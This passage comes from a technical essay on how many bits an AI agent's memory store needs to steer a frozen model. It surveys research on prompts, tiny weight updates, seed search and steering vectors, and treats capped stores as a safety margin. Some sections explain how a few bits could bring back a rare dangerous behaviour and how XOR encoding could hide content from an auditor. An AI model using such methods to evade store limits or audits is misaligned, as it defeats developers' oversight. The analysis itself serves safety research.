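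The vectors also disturbed the models' other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues trained a vector to reproduce the text of each multiple-choice question, then placed it before the full question. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing would give 25%. When the model had to write out its answers to MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, accuracy dropped to almost zero. A random vector did little harm, so the damage came from how the vector was trained and not merely from the presence of an unfamiliar input. Blocking the model's access to the vector in its first few layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model could then no longer reproduce the text from the vector.

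A behaviour is a complete rule for all inputs, and these vectors select rules that handle one text perfectly and most other things badly. The number of bits needed to reproduce a text therefore doesn't reveal the number needed for a useful skill. But the vectors were optimised only to reproduce the text, not to preserve the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues cite earlier work in which vectors trained on tasks came close to the results of retraining the whole model as models grew larger. The poor performance on other inputs is a reason to measure skills directly, but it doesn't show that a small stored state can't select them.

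### Short prompts and unlikely words

Most agents read their notes as text rather than using them as seeds. For them, log₂(1/p) can be far from the number of bits a behaviour actually needs, as some early experiments on prompts illustrate. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. The prompts did not have to make sense to a human. The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

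Prompts could make the actual next token of the passage the most likely one in at least 97% of cases. For the 75 tokens that were originally most likely, the rate was at least 85%. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, the rate was only 46% with Falcon-7b. But some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer, and among the successful cases the required prompt length hardly depended on how unlikely the token had been.

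This much control from a short prompt is well within the counting bound. Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token carries up to 16 bits. A four-token prompt carries up to 64 bits and a ten-token prompt up to 160, while choosing one output token takes only 16. There are about 280 trillion four-token prompts for every possible target token. By this count, the failures are more surprising than the successes, though a failed search does not prove that no suitable prompt exists.

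The experiments show that a rare output doesn't always need a long note. If an output has a one-in-a-trillion chance without a prompt, an agent that can only make random attempts needs 40 bits to select it by seed. But a decoder that follows instructions can be given the word to repeat, and naming any token in Falcon's vocabulary takes at most 16 bits.

Producing a single token is a very simple behaviour, and evidence suggests that ordinary prompting gives less control over larger ones. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimated which properties of a model's replies, such as length or formality, a user can bring about in a conversation. Models were seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks, and the results varied greatly between models and tasks. Plain-language notes may therefore give an agent much less control over its behaviour than the best possible notes would.

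Their method samples conversations and ignores any outcome with a probability below a chosen threshold, a limit that matters for a capped store. With ten possible outcomes, a 1% threshold and a 5% risk of error, their formula requires about 530 conversations. If an outcome never appears, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such conversations lead to it, but one specially chosen prompt may still produce it. Lowering the threshold to one in a trillion would take over five trillion conversations.

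*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether every output of a network can be produced by some input. It analyses the network's components separately, because a chain of components has this property if each component does. However, the input that produces a given output can be any size, so the property alone doesn't determine whether that input would fit in a small store.

### Improbability as a safety margin

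Suppose a developer samples a model a trillion times without a note and sees a dangerous behaviour once. That rate may be acceptable in ordinary use. But if the agent controls a store that works as a seed, about 40 bits (five ordinary characters) are enough to bring the behaviour back in every session. If the decoder reads the store as text, even fewer bits may be enough.

A behaviour's probability without a note is the wrong quantity to measure because it can vary enormously between prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely individual queries were to produce behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry. The highest probability they observed rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Picking the best from 1,000 times as many queries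 adds about 10 bits of selection. A store of 1,000 bits allows a far wider choice, and an agent can search for effective notes instead of drawing them at random.

The number of bits needed also depends on why a behaviour is improbable. If the model knows how to do something but its training discourages it, a note only has to counteract that training, which may take very few bits. A few bits help little with arbitrary information, such as a random 256-bit key. A k-bit note can raise the chance of producing the right key by a factor of at most 2^k, so even with 216 bits the chance is no better than one in a trillion.

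A similar rule holds for behaviours in general if the developer tests with random notes instead of none. If some k-bit note leads to a behaviour with probability s, a random note matches it with probability 2^−k, so random notes lead to the behaviour at least s × 2^−k of the time. A rate well below 2^−k therefore rules out any reliable note, at least for the inputs in the test. The developer can try all million or so notes for a 20-bit store, but confirming such a low rate for a 1,000-bit store would take more than 10^301 trials.

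## How few bits have changed what real models can do

Nobody can calculate from first principles how many bits a real skill requires, but an experiment can set an upper limit. If a k-bit note makes a decoder solve more problems, the improvement requires at most k bits with that decoder. In 2026, researchers obtained sizeable gains in mathematics from a few hundred bits. Fixed software used each note, which was not text, to adjust the model's weights or outputs. The decoder D therefore consists of the original weights, this software and any random numbers it generates.

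### Thirteen numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times, and a program checked the final answers. A training method called GRPO then made the more successful attempts in each group of four more likely. They went through the collection three times, for a total of about 90,000 attempts.

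Training of this kind usually adjusts every weight, or at least millions of added numbers. Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, can adjust as few as one. Adjusting a single number raised the model's accuracy on new problems by about 4 points from 76%. Accuracy reached 91% with 13 numbers of 16 bits each (208 bits, or 26 bytes) and 95% with 120 numbers (1,920 bits).

Most of a language model's weights form large tables called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks a matrix W down into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by how strongly W connects them. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest pairs, described by U, Σ and V, and replaces W with

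W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Each P is a 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers that never changes. Training sets only the v's, and many weight matrices can share the same v's, so the total can be very small. An agent's software could recompute U, Σ and V from the frozen weights and generate the P's from a fixed seed, so the store would need to hold only the v's. The P's determine which changes to the weights the v's can express, but contain no mathematical knowledge.

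At 8 bits per character, the two Hermes memory files could hold more than 130 updates of this size. The updates would have no effect, though, because Hermes reads the files as text and has no software for applying updates to the weights.

Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, did much worse at this size. It reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and worked best with a million or more. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every detail of a solution, including many, such as wording and layout, that have nothing to do with whether it is correct. Much of this information is arbitrary to the model. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. This explanation is a hypothesis, and they note that the comparison might differ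 if the model imitated its own solutions.

The 208 bits are also far too few to hold the answers to 7,500 training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA's small size to derive guarantees about performance on new problems.

### Harder problems and a different baseline

Morris and colleagues also trained the model on 8,523 difficult competition problems and tested it on six collections. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three of them and the average over all six:

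| Numbers trained | Bits | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 208 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 3,136 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | about 122 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 numbers achieved, on average, about two thirds of the gain from retraining every weight. AIME has only 30 problems, so the dramatic-looking result there reflects an increase from one solved problem to about five.

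The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in this table, not 76%. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from another group's earlier study, which used a different evaluation set-up. Against the 88.2% baseline, the 13 numbers add less than 4 points on GSM8K instead of 15. If a different set-up can add 12 points without any training, much of the rise from 76% to 91% may come from how the model presents its answers. The gains on MATH-500 and AIME are also less certain, because different groups measured the untrained and trained models.

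Independent experiments have had mixed results. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLoRA on ten models. They found little to gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning. Even LoRA, a standard method that here trained up to tens of millions of numbers, added only 2.9 points. Kulkarni and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed about three times as many in their competition training, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

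The gains were clear on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not had that extra training. Training four numbers with reinforcement learning added 6.9 points on MATH-500, training 256 added 16.9, and LoRA with 81 million added 28.5. Kulkarni and colleagues then replaced reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which tries out values, fits a statistical model of how accuracy depends on them, and uses that model to choose the next values. This added 10.3 points with four numbers and 5.8 with one. Even at 32 bits each, four numbers take up 128 bits.

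Other model families responded much less, which makes Qwen2.5 an unusually favourable decoder. With four numbers or fewer, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points from reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer numbers to come within 5% of their best performance. Training 16 numbers gave the 3-billion-weight model only 29% of the average gain from full training, while training 13 gave the 7-billion-weight model about 66%. Morris and colleagues expect that a handful of numbers may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights, but they did not test models that large.

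### Fifty seeds out of five thousand

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, improved models without any step-by-step training. They added a little random noise to every weight of a model, using 5,000 different seeds to generate 5,000 slightly different models. They tested each one on 200 sample problems and kept the best 50. All 50 models answer each new question, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

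The list of 5,000 seeds can be part of D, so the store only has to record which 50 to use. There are about 2^400 ways to choose 50 seeds from 5,000, so this takes about 400 bits. A seed's position in the list also determines how strong its noise is, so the strength needs no extra bits. Recording only the best seed would take 13 bits, but a single modified model did substantially worse than the vote.

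Gan and Isola compared the method with two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly make random changes and move the weights towards those that score well. All methods had the same amount of computation for training. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model and test | Unchanged | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | 50 seeds |
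|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, chemistry | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into a sum that equals a target. The chemistry test asks it to classify reactions.

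The comparison favours the seeds, because they give 50 answers to every question while the other models in the table give one. When Gan and Isola used voting for the other models as well, all three training methods reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B. Training a single model to imitate the 50 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM8K from 87.1% to 84.3%. It also produces new weights, which 400 bits can describe only if D can repeat the training.

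How much the method helps depends heavily on the model. On Countdown, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 from 0.1% to 8.4% at 0.5 billion weights, from 6.7% to 52.7% at 1.5 billion, and from 10.0% to 58.4% at 3 billion. Random changes also do less damage to large models. At 0.5 billion weights, all 500 random changes that Gan and Isola tried lowered accuracy on GSM8K, while at 32 billion, 64% of the changes left it at least as high as before.

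The method didn't improve GPT-2, an old model with 0.1 billion weights. With untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. The choice of seeds conveys just as many bits in these cases, so the difference must come from what the decoder has already learned.

Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern with small networks that continue a curve. None of 1,000 random changes to an untrained network made it continue a straight line well. Random changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced a variety of continuations, some of them good. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so random changes had little to improve.

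### What voting achieves with an empty store

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains and showed that they don't require changing the weights. They kept the model frozen and gave each token in its vocabulary a fixed random bonus or penalty, which made the model slightly more or less likely to use that token throughout. They generated 1,000 such lists, kept the 50 that did best on sample problems, and took a vote. Recording which 50 lists were kept takes about 280 bits.

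These lists of random preferences for some words over others contain no mathematics and change nothing inside the network, but with OLMo-3-7B they raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%. Using 50 out of 5,000 changes to the weights gave 80.7%.

Dufour and colleagues also tried voting alone. They had the unchanged model answer each question repeatedly with ordinary random sampling and took the most common answer, which needs no stored bits at all:

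| OLMo-3-7B | One answer | Voting alone | 50 of 1,000 token lists | 50 of 5,000 weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in the store | 0 | 0 | about 280 | about 400 |
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 |

For this model, most of the improvement comes from answering many times and counting votes, which fixed software could do with nothing stored. On MATH-500, the 280 bits add fewer than 4 points to the score from voting alone. Gan and Isola had reported a much smaller benefit from voting, with a score of only 66.8% on Countdown.

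Selecting the weight changes matters more for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at most 34.3% with voting alone and reached 37.4% with selected weight changes. On the chemistry test, the selected changes beat voting by much more, but mainly because the selected models gave the most common reaction class more often. They still scored below a program that always gives that class.

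These results make Gan and Isola's experiment much weaker evidence about stored bits. The method does store 400 bits, but those bits produce only a small part of the gain. Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers don't have this problem, because they change a single model that needs no vote.

### One constant vector per layer

Small updates may work because the model already has the ability and the update only needs to make the model use it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this idea in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, using 18 models and 17 tasks that ranged from sorting news articles to answering graduate-level exam questions.

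Each layer of a transformer outputs a vector, called the hidden state, for every token. Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer and added it to the hidden state at every position. These vectors are the same for every input, so the frozen model has to compute everything that makes the answer to one question differ from the answer to another.

Average accuracy was 62.0% without training and 74.6% with the constant vectors. LoRA, which can change the hidden state differently for each input, reached 74.5%. Retraining all the weights for the same number of steps gave 71.8%. The constant vectors and LoRA solved largely the same problems. Of the questions that one newly got right, the other typically got 82% right too.

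The vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B contain about 40,000 numbers, or roughly 640,000 bits at 16 bits each, more than 20 times the raw size of the Hermes files. Coarser rounding might shrink them a great deal. In nine further tests of specific behaviours, the vectors typically kept at least 90% of their effect when Gröger and colleagues rotated them by up to 34 degrees, or made them 20% shorter or 34% longer. They did not try to find the smallest number of bits needed.

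### Arbitrary rules are harder to select

The nine behaviours included traits, such as answering in French or as a pirate, and simple operations on the input, such as repeating its last word. Two others were a cipher with an arbitrary key and an arbitrary lookup table. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA on each behaviour, then replaced what it added for each input with a constant average. This kept 92% of the gain on the simple operations, 88% on the traits, 84% on the cipher and only 64% on the lookup table. A constant can switch on an operation the model can already perform, but the entries of an arbitrary table have to come from the training data.

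Training constant vectors directly on tables worked better, up to a limit. The models reproduced 216 of 300 entries on average, but only 115 of 500, while LoRA still reproduced about 95% of the 500. Similarly, the vectors that Kuratov and colleagues trained to reproduce texts conveyed far less than their raw size would allow.

The contrast is sharper with very few training examples. After training on eight examples, the constant vectors achieved 59% of their eventual gain on traits, measured on instructions not used in training. After training on eight entries of a lookup table, the model with these vectors correctly answered 28% of questions about those entries and 0.1% of questions about the others. Eight examples can indicate which of its existing behaviours a model should use, but they contain no information about the rest of a random table.

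Gröger and colleagues also tested when the abilities appear. They took saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training and tried to make each one answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of training, constant vectors succeeded with 7 or 8 of them, while LoRA succeeded with at least 40. After 105 billion tokens, when the model had learned more, constant vectors succeeded with 38 to 41.

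In a last test, they trained constant vectors on six rules for sorting lists of made-up words and checked whether a simple statistical procedure could find the right answer in the untrained model's hidden states. Across four models, the vectors learned only rules whose answers the procedure could find. LoRA sometimes went further. On a rule that depended on the number of vowels, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the vectors stayed at 36% to 37% with two of the models, but a large LoRA reached 52% and 55%. Training can therefore add something the model lacked, at least when it can change enough parameters.

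### What random search can miss

Gröger and colleagues repeated Gan and Isola's random search with 300 changes to the weights at each of several noise levels. They counted a change as a success if it improved accuracy by at least 10 points on problems not used to select it. They found such changes in 12 of the 18 models on GSM8K, but for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour across the nine behaviours.

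The search succeeded more often when the target was wider, meaning that the trained vectors could be rotated or rescaled further before losing half their effect. It succeeded 17% of the time in the widest quarter of the combinations and never in the narrowest quarter. It found nothing in any model for the three narrowest behaviours, which were answering in French, as a pirate and as a grumpy critic.

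Yet models can do all three when given a short instruction to do so. A search through a few hundred random changes can miss an ability that a few words would bring out, so its failure isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Were the strategies already latent?

A latent strategy is a way of acting that the frozen model is already capable of but uses only when something selects it. Morris and colleagues offer latent strategies as one explanation of their results. The model may already know the mathematics and only need to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

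The experiments support to different degrees the idea that the abilities were already in the model. Constant vectors work well only after the original training has gone far enough, and random changes do nothing for untrained networks. Dufour and colleagues' token lists improve performance at mathematics without changing the network. This makes it even more likely that the abilities were already there, but it counts against Gan and Isola's explanation that the weights near those of a large model contain many specialists. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out such specialists, and they tested no language model with more than 7 billion weights.

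Better answer formatting accounted for only part of the improvement when Gan and Isola tested Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. There, 50 seeds selected from 3,000 reached 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems the unchanged model had solved but answered in a form the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. The selected models lost 0.7 points on problems the unchanged model had got right. Part of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting.

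The 12.3 points show that formatting isn't the whole explanation, but they don't establish a new ability. They are the difference between a vote among 50 models and a single answer from one model, and the unchanged model might have solved many of the same problems by voting over several of its own answers. The size of the gain also depends on the checker. The two parts add up to more than 31 points, but in Gan and Isola's main comparison the unchanged model scores 79.8%, only about 7 points below the final score.

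The models may also have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during their original training, in which case a few bits might help them recall solutions instead of working them out. Morris and colleagues mention this earlier exposure as a possible reason why Qwen responds so strongly. Gan and Isola included OLMo-3 partly because its training data are public, and it improved as well. But the experiments with 13 numbers or fewer have no comparable check, and their results with other model families were weak, so earlier exposure could still explain Qwen's results.

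Whether D supplies a method or a memorised solution makes little difference to a bit limit, but it matters for predicting what a short note could do on problems that nobody has solved. If the gains come from recall, these experiments provide little evidence about such problems.

Another possibility is that developers had trained some models to perform below their true ability, and random noise undid that training. Gan and Isola consider this unlikely because the method also improved the base version of OLMo-3, whose published training process includes no such training.

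The gains also level off. Gan and Isola found that adding seeds or using larger models eventually brought little further improvement, and they leave open how far their method can go beyond the original model's abilities. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, four numbers achieved about a quarter of LoRA's gain, and 256 achieved about 60%. A small store can provide a useful part of the gain from training, but no experiment has shown that it can provide all of it. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they caution that their result may not carry over to science or creative writing, for example.

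Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues for the second view. It reports that, for all four pairs of models tested, a LoRA update trained on just 100 problems to imitate a model that had undergone reinforcement learning matched that model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. However, the update had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the model, or about 19 to 34 million for a model with 7 billion weights. It could store far more than a choice between existing strategies, so its size alone doesn't show which view is right.

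The answer also depends on what counts as an existing ability. If a model solves a type of problem once in a million attempts before training and reliably afterward, one can say either that it already had the ability or that training gave it a new one. In either case, reliably selecting a successful attempt takes about 20 bits by the rule log₂(1/p).

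## Whether a long search can be packed into a short note

That 20-bit note replaces a million attempts. An agent might likewise use a year of computation to search for a good note, then leave the next session a few dozen bits that let it start where the search ended. Whether this is possible depends on both the information the search adds and the computation its result saves. A note can save an enormous amount of computation while adding no information.

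### The information a search adds

When an agent generates N candidates and keeps one, its choice adds at most log₂ N bits, because any reader that can generate the same list can identify the candidate by its position. Seed numbers are short for this reason. Doubling the length of the search raises the limit by only one bit.

The average effect on the output is slightly smaller. Suppose the agent draws n outputs from D and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. Let u be the share of D's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a single random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of the selected outputs from the original ones is therefore

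∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The logarithms are natural, so dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits. Keeping the best of two outputs adds 0.28 bits, the best of 1,000 adds 8.5, and the best of a million adds 18.5.

The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score, and ties reduce the gain. If the test only distinguishes pass from fail and half of D's outputs pass, keeping the best of 1,000 adds just one bit. The agent would usually have found a passing output within the first few tries.

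Feedback has a similar limit. T pass/fail results have 2^T possible records, so they convey at most T bits however the agent uses them. They usually convey far less, because most results are easy to predict. If one candidate in a trillion passes, the agent needs about a trillion tests on average to find one that does. But the position of that first success determines the whole record, and its entropy is only about 41 bits.

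### The computation a note saves

Suppose a reader with a k-bit note completes a task in one attempt. Without the note, a reader that can recognise success could try every k-bit string in turn and would succeed after at most 2^k attempts. The note can therefore save no more than about 2^k attempts. Similarly, if the agent leaves the last ten bits out of the note, the next session can recover them in about a thousand attempts.

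The actual saving depends on how quickly the reader could have done the task by other means. Factoring a large number is a good example because researchers recently measured how much work it takes. RSA-896 is a 270-digit (896-bit) number from an old public challenge. It is the product of two primes, and a widely used form of encryption relies on such primes being hard to find. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which Weis found with Claude on 19 September 2026.

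The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that up to 2,048 GPUs, the type of chip also used to train language models, ran at once, and that Claude helped adapt an existing open-source program to run on them. The method itself did not become significantly faster. Neither article gives a price, but Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* gives one for RSA-260, a slightly smaller 862-bit number that another engineer, Eric Lu, had factored earlier that month. That factorization took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost an estimated $414,000. At the same rate, 30 GPU-years would cost about $900,000.

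Each factor of RSA-896 has 135 digits and takes 448 bits to store. A reader that has RSA-896 and one factor can find the other with a single division. The two Hermes memory files have room for 63 such factors.

By the usual measures, though, the factor adds little or no information. The challenge number already determines it, so an observer with unlimited time would learn nothing from the note. The factor's Kolmogorov complexity given the challenge number is also tiny, because a short program can find it by trying one divisor after another. Neither measure counts the time this search takes.

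The work saved is also far below the ceiling of 2^448 trials. If each GPU performs 100 trillion operations a second, 30 GPU-years amount to about 2^76 operations. The method Weis used is much faster than trying every divisor, so a reader without the note would use it too. Better methods reduce the saving further. Root.cz reports that Lu cut the computation needed in practice for the most demanding step about tenfold from earlier public work.

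The note can also exist without anyone having done the work it saves. The people who set the challenge chose the two primes first and multiplied them, so they could have written the same 448-bit note instantly.

### Ten bits that settle 1,023 questions

A computer program either halts, meaning it eventually finishes, or runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict which will happen for every program. Suppose D contains a list of 1,023 programs. The number that halt is between 0 and 1,023, so it fits in exactly 10 bits.

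A reader that knows this number can work out whether each program on the list ever finishes. It runs the programs in turn, one step at a time, and counts how many have finished. When the count reaches the stored number, every program still running will run forever.

This is consistent with the counting bound. The programs on the list already determine all 1,023 answers, so only one table is correct, whereas random labels could form any of a vast number of tables. The reader needs the 10 bits only to know when to stop waiting, which running the programs would not reveal.

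The reader still has to run the programs. If the slowest one to halt takes a thousand years, the reader needs at least that long to be sure that the remaining programs never halt. The next session can answer at once only if the agent stores the answers themselves, which can take up to 1,023 bits. The agent may also be unable to get the count. If it has run the programs for a year and seen 400 of them halt, it knows only that the count is at least 400, unless it can prove that the rest will never halt.

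Chaitin's Omega extends the idea to all programs. It is the probability that a general-purpose computer halts when coin tosses determine its program. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes its digits as the most compressed form of the information needed to solve the halting problem. The first n bits of Omega are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. The reader again runs all programs side by side and, each time one halts, adds its probability to a total. Once the total reaches the value given by the first n bits, no other program of up to n bits can halt, because its probability would push the total above Omega.

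Many mathematical questions can be restated as whether a particular program halts. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a few thousand bits of Omega would settle the conjecture in principle. But the time needed to use the first n bits grows faster than any function of n that a computer can calculate. If such a function gave an upper limit on the time, a computer could decide whether any program halts by running it for that long, and Turing proved that no computer can decide this for every program.

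### When a long search fits

By contrast, looking up a label in a table of random labels for 10,000 account numbers takes no time, but the table is too long to store. Even if an agent with a 1,000-bit store had enough computation to try every possible note, the best one would reproduce only about 68% of the labels in an average table.

An agent can therefore save the result of a long search in a short note if that result can be described briefly to the model that will decode it and used quickly.

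| Note | Length | Work to find it | Work to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of RSA-896 | 448 bits | about 30 GPU-years | one division |
| Seed for a plan that D writes once in a trillion attempts | about 40 bits | about a trillion attempts | one attempt |
| Number of programs that halt, out of 1,023 | 10 bits | no general method | running them until the last one halts |
| 10,000 random labels | 10,000 bits | none, after seeing the labels | looking one up |

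Both conditions depend on D. A note that names a known proof method is short only if the model has learned the method, and quick to use only if the model can apply it without much trial and error.

### Information for a reader with limited time

Standard information theory counts the factor of RSA-896 as no information because it assumes a reader with unlimited time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that this assumption leads to wrong conclusions about what real systems learn. They discuss AlphaZero, which learned games by playing against itself, without human data. The rules of the games and the training method are simple to describe, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains hardly any information, even though it is large and plays better than any human.

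A description of a game's rules and the training method is a short note, but using it takes a great deal of computation. The trained network takes up much more space, but it can play immediately. An agent with a small store might have room only for the description, and it would then have to repeat the training in each new session.

Finzi and colleagues propose two measures for an observer with limited computation. Time-bounded entropy measures what the observer cannot predict, and epiplexity measures the structure it can learn. They define epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed limit on computation. A file of random keys has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity.

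By these measures, computation can create information. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and some groups of cells behave like moving objects. An observer with unlimited time could simulate every cell, but one with less time does better to learn the kinds of objects and how they behave, which the rules don't describe.

The counting bound still applies to anything an agent computes, because it does not depend on where the note came from. The limit on what later outputs reveal about the past is less useful here. If an agent would store the factor of RSA-896 whatever its users did, the note carries no information about them. A developer who measured only how much the agent retained from its experience would get zero, although the note saves 30 GPU-years of work.

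Limited computation also affects which data count as arbitrary. Finzi and colleagues point out that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks completely random to any observer that lacks the seed and has a realistic amount of time. Suppose the 10,000 account labels came from such a generator with a 128-bit seed. An agent that sees the seed can store the whole table in 128 bits. An agent that sees only the labels could in theory find the seed by trying all 2^128 possibilities, but in practice it would need 10,000 bits. A developer who relies on the table being too large for the store must therefore ensure that the agent never sees how it was generated.

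### Logical depth

Bennett proposed a way to measure how much computation went into making an object. Suppose coin tosses determine a computer's program. Let P(x) be the probability that the program prints x and then halts, and let P_t(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x)/P(x) < 2^−b.

Believing that x was produced in fewer than t steps means accepting a coincidence less likely than tossing b tails in a row with a fair coin.

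A random string is shallow, because the most plausible way to produce it is a program that contains the string and prints it. A million zeros are also shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep, though nobody has proved it. They look random, but a short program can compute them, and no known short program does so quickly.

Bennett's slow-growth law states that a fast process has only a small probability of turning shallow objects into a deep one. The exact version leaves some room in both the number of steps and the confidence. In his example, a bottle of sterile nutrient solution practically never turns into a bacterial culture by itself, but it soon does after someone adds a single bacterium. One bacterium seems far more complex than none and only slightly less complex than the full bottle. A note that contains the result of a long search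 can have a similar effect on a capable model.

If a session quickly produces a deep result, its depth must therefore have come from the note, from D or from the session's inputs. A frozen model's weights come from an enormous computation, so a deep result does not prove that the agent did a long search of its own.

A very short note cannot be strong evidence of a long search. A program that prints a k-bit note is only slightly longer than k bits, so coin tosses would produce that program with a probability not far below 2^−k. We can therefore have at most about k bits of confidence that the note is deep, meaning that it came from a long computation. However long an agent took to find a 20-bit note, a random guess would match it about once in a million attempts.

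Bennett also shows that two shallow objects can be deep in combination. If x is a deep string and r is a random string of the same length, flipping each bit of x wherever r has a 1 gives a string y that looks as random as r. Anyone with both r and y can recover x at once by flipping the same bits back. If D contains r, an agent can store y, and an auditor who examines only the store would see random bits, with no sign of x or the computation that produced it.

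### The replay argument

One might argue that a small store can never add much to what a frozen model can already do. Suppose someone has the model, a list of all 2^k possible notes and a way to score how well the model performs with each. They could run the model with every note and keep the best one. A fresh copy of the model could then match whatever the agent had achieved with its store after years of use, without any of that experience. The store's only benefit would be to save at most 2^k trials.

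The strength of this argument depends mainly on the number of bits. Suppose one trial takes ten minutes and a developer can run 1,000 copies of the model at the same time:

| Bit limit | Possible notes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about ten minutes |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | about a week |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | about 20 years |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | about 21,000 years |
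| 100 bits | about 10^30 | about 2 × 10^22 years |

A 20-bit store can replace a search of about a million trials, which a large company could repeat. Repeating the search that a 100-bit store can replace would take about 40 trillion years, even at a billion trials a second.

The agent could not have carried out 2^100 trials either, so it must have found its 100-bit note some other way. If that method was efficient, other people may be able to use it too. Morris and colleagues, for instance, needed only about 90,000 attempts to find a useful 208-bit update, and anyone with the same problems and software can repeat that training without trying all 2^208 possibilities. Reproducing a k-bit note therefore takes no more computation than repeating the original search or running 2^k trials, whichever is less.

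The original search can't always be repeated. The agent may have relied on replies from users who have since left, or on events that will not happen again. If nobody kept other records, the only way left to recover what the agent knew is to try every possible note. A 100-bit note could then hold the results of work that nobody could repeat, because there are too many 100-bit notes to try.

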